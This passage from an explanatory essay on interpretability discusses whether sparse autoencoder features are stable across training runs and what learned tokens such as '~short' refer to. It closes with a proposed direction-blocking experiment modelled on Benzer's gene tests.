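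Favouring few active features can produce such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, so a blue square needs only one. The larger dictionary has fewer features active at once, but the network itself may use colour and shape separately.

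The simpler parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original directions, so the Einstein feature may contain more than its parts. A word can also refer to a feature that is divisible. Benzer showed that crossing over can divide a gene, and biologists still accepted that genes exist.

### The same data, a different start

A bigger worry is that the features may depend on chance. Each training run begins with random numbers, which should not affect the result if the method discovers something that was already in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of the model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random starting numbers. Each autoencoder learned 32,768 features. Paulo and Belrose paired each feature from one autoencoder with a feature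 from the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall.

They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An autoencoder has one set of directions for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same match under both sets, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, an average of about 35% of the features in each run had no match in any other run.

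Some unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in other runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. Removing stable features from the reconstructed activations made GPT-2's predictions considerably worse, while removing four times as many unstable features had much less effect.

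They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Most of the stable features disappeared, but a language model could still write descriptions of the random network's features that predicted fairly well when those features would be active. So a convincing description of a feature is poor evidence that the model has learned anything corresponding to it, and stability across runs is better evidence.

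The unstable features still reflected some real structure. Two people can describe the same flat field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and south-east. In an artificial test, Gerasimov's group created 100 known features and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. GPT-2's unstable features also occupied much the same region from run to run, though the region was broad, covering roughly 60% of the available dimensions. A word for an unstable feature may therefore refer to an arbitrary axis in a real region.

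How much agreement researchers find also depends on the autoencoders' settings and the amount of training data. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, about 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two autoencoders can thus rebuild activations about equally well with mostly different features, much as a learned word and a description can shorten answers equally well without referring to the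 same thing.

There is less evidence about agreement between different models. Their activations have different coordinates, so one cannot simply compare directions. Lan and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by features are similar across language models. This suggests that models organise information in similar ways, but not that they have the same individual features.

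### The best case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a model builds its activations from *M* basic features and uses at most *K* of them for any text. It proves that if the features occur in enough different combinations, and are distinct enough to recover from the activations, no other set of *M* features can reproduce the activations for every text exactly with at most *K* features each. A smaller set would need at least 2*K* features for some texts.

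They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree with no sidewalk beside it, which takes "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks work better in the long run.

The proof does not show that any model is built this way, but the theory predicts that a small dictionary should contain the most common basic features and that larger dictionaries should keep them. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis,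 an older method of finding directions, the typical share was 1%.

The theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits in a larger dictionary will return in a still larger one. A feature for words beginning with "a" did this. However, it no longer split when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, so too tight a limit on that number may have caused the split. Such a limit could also explain some of the compounds that Leask's group found.

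But in the experiments with different random starts, loosening the limit to allow more active features made the runs agree less. The theory requires a suitable limit, and nobody knows the right one in advance. Peng's group also did not study models that write text, so their results do not show that persistent features cause any particular behaviour.

### Does changing a direction change the behaviour?

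To find out whether a direction causes a behaviour, researchers have to change it and see what happens. They can add the direction to the activations, which tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, or remove it, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if certain activations occur whenever a model refuses a request, a researcher can detect refusal from them. If changing them makes the model refuse, they influence refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that they are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that changing them will work on a new kind of request.

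A stronger test is possible when several things can trigger the same behaviour. A model might refuse because a request is dangerous, because its instructions rule out the topic, or because the request contains a word it has learned to respond to with a refusal. If removing one direction stopped all three kinds of refusal without changing other answers, the three kinds would probably share a cause. Adding the direction could not show this, because it might produce refusals through a mechanism that none of the three uses.

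*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) compares two ways of changing how Llama 3.1 describes its own processing. Dadfar found a direction in the model's activations by comparing those for the word "glint" when the model was examining itself and when it was describing a lake at sunrise. Adding this direction increased the model's use of introspective words by about 0.6 standard deviations. Telling the model that it was mere statistical pattern-matching reduced their use by about 1.2 standard deviations. Both changes affected the same behaviour, but this doesn't show that the prompt works through the direction. Testing that would require holding the activations along this direction fixed while changing the prompt. The study is also by a single independent researcher and relies on counts of particular words, so it is weak evidence even for the direction's role.

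### Cause, role or shorthand

On a realist reading, "~short" names a particular internal state that makes Gemma's answers short. The best argument for this reading is that it explains why the word works on requests that were not in its training examples. The stability of some features, and their near disappearance in a random network, also show that a trained model contains repeatable structure that its observers did not invent. For the realist to be right, the same state must cause the effect in most of the cases where "~short" works, and plug-in evaluation cannot show this. Realism does not require a unique and complete list of features, just as the fruit fly's white gene is real even though biologists can divide a chromosome into genes in several ways.

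On a role-based reading, "~short" refers to whatever makes answers short, which may differ from case to case. The instrumental gene works this way, since different changes in the DNA can all count as the gene for wrinkled peas. This reading lets people use one word for several models. Gemma and Mistral, for example, both learned a word for short answers, though they have no activations in common. The reading also suits a model in which meanings are spread out. Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that what a model has learned about a word's referent must be distributed over many numbers, which also serve other words.

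The disadvantage is that the word would almost certainly refer to something, just as "phlogiston" would if it meant "whatever causes combustion". A researcher who finds a state that fills the role in Gemma also learns little about how to change the behaviour in Mistral.

On an instrumental reading, "~short" abbreviates the fact that answers get shorter when the token is in the request, and does not refer to an internal cause. "Habit strength" could similarly abbreviate a law about training and responses. (The instrumental gene, despite its name, belongs with the role-based reading, because breeders take it to be a cause.) The output tests support all of the instrumental reading, which is enough for anyone who only wants short answers. Using it also avoids mistaking one dictionary's arbitrary axis for a part of the model.

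The instrumental reading has a weakness: a summary of past outputs gives no reason to expect the same effect on a new request. A frozen model is a fixed calculation, so something in it produces each short answer. The instrumental reading is most convincing if the causes of these answers have nothing in common except that they make the answers short.

### An illustration: two words for one behaviour

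The following test, based on Benzer's test of whether two mutations damage the same function, illustrates how researchers might choose between these readings. This report does not describe anyone running it.

1. Train two words, "~short" and "~brief", in the same frozen model. Start them from unrelated embeddings, and use different requests and different writers for their examples.
2. Run many requests with "~short" and without it, and average the activations at a middle layer in each case. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction *a* that "~short" uses.
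3. Block the direction by returning the activations along it to their ordinary value. If *h* is the current activations and *h*₀ is the average without a learned word, the blocked activations are

$$h'=h-\big[(h-h_0)\cdot a\big]\,a$$

4. Check that "~short" no longer shortens answers.
5. Use "~brief" with the block still in place. Then repeat the test the other way round, with the direction for "~brief" blocked.

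Like Benzer's test, this one needs a control, which is a third learned word for something unrelated, such as flattery. All learned words are unfamiliar tokens, so the direction might only indicate that the request contains one. If blocking the direction also stops the word for flattery from working, the block has disabled learned words in general, and we can't conclude anything about brevity from it.

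| Result of blocking the direction for "~short" | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "~Short" and "~brief" both fail, but the word for flattery works | Both words depend on one internal cause, as the realist expects | Both sets of examples were also blunt, and the words share a cause of bluntness |
| "~Short" fails, but "~brief" works | Different causes fill one role | "~Brief" uses the same region along a slightly different axis |
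| "~Short" still works | "~Short" does not need this direction at this layer | Its cause is spread over several directions, or acts at another layer |

If blocking the direction stops both words from working, the words might still share only the model's signal to stop writing. Every short answer has to end early, so two different internal states could both act through that signal. Blocking the direction at several layers would help, since separate routes might be visible in early layers and merge later. Another test would be to ask for a short answer in plain English. If that request still worked with the direction blocked, the shared cause would be specific to the learned words and not to brevity in general.

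If only "~short" fails, the researchers should widen the block from a single direction to a small subspace, because the unstable features in GPT-2 show that one region can have many possible axes. But a block that is too wide will damage the model and make everything fail. The model might also have a backup process that shortens answers only when the usual one is unavailable. In that case "~brief" would still shorten answers under the block, even though both words normally act through the same cause.

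If "~short" still has its effect under every small block at every layer, the instrumental reading becomes more plausible, though the researchers may have looked for the wrong kind of cause. Partial results are also likely. A block might remove 60% of the effect of "~short" and 30% of the effect of "~brief", which would suggest that the words share only some of their causes.

A single pair of words could give a misleading result by chance, so it would be better to train ten or twenty and block the direction for each in turn. If the words fell into clear groups, as Benzer's mutants did, researchers would have a reason to name each group separately. If the groups overlapped in no consistent way, researchers would be partly choosing where to separate one cause of brevity from another.
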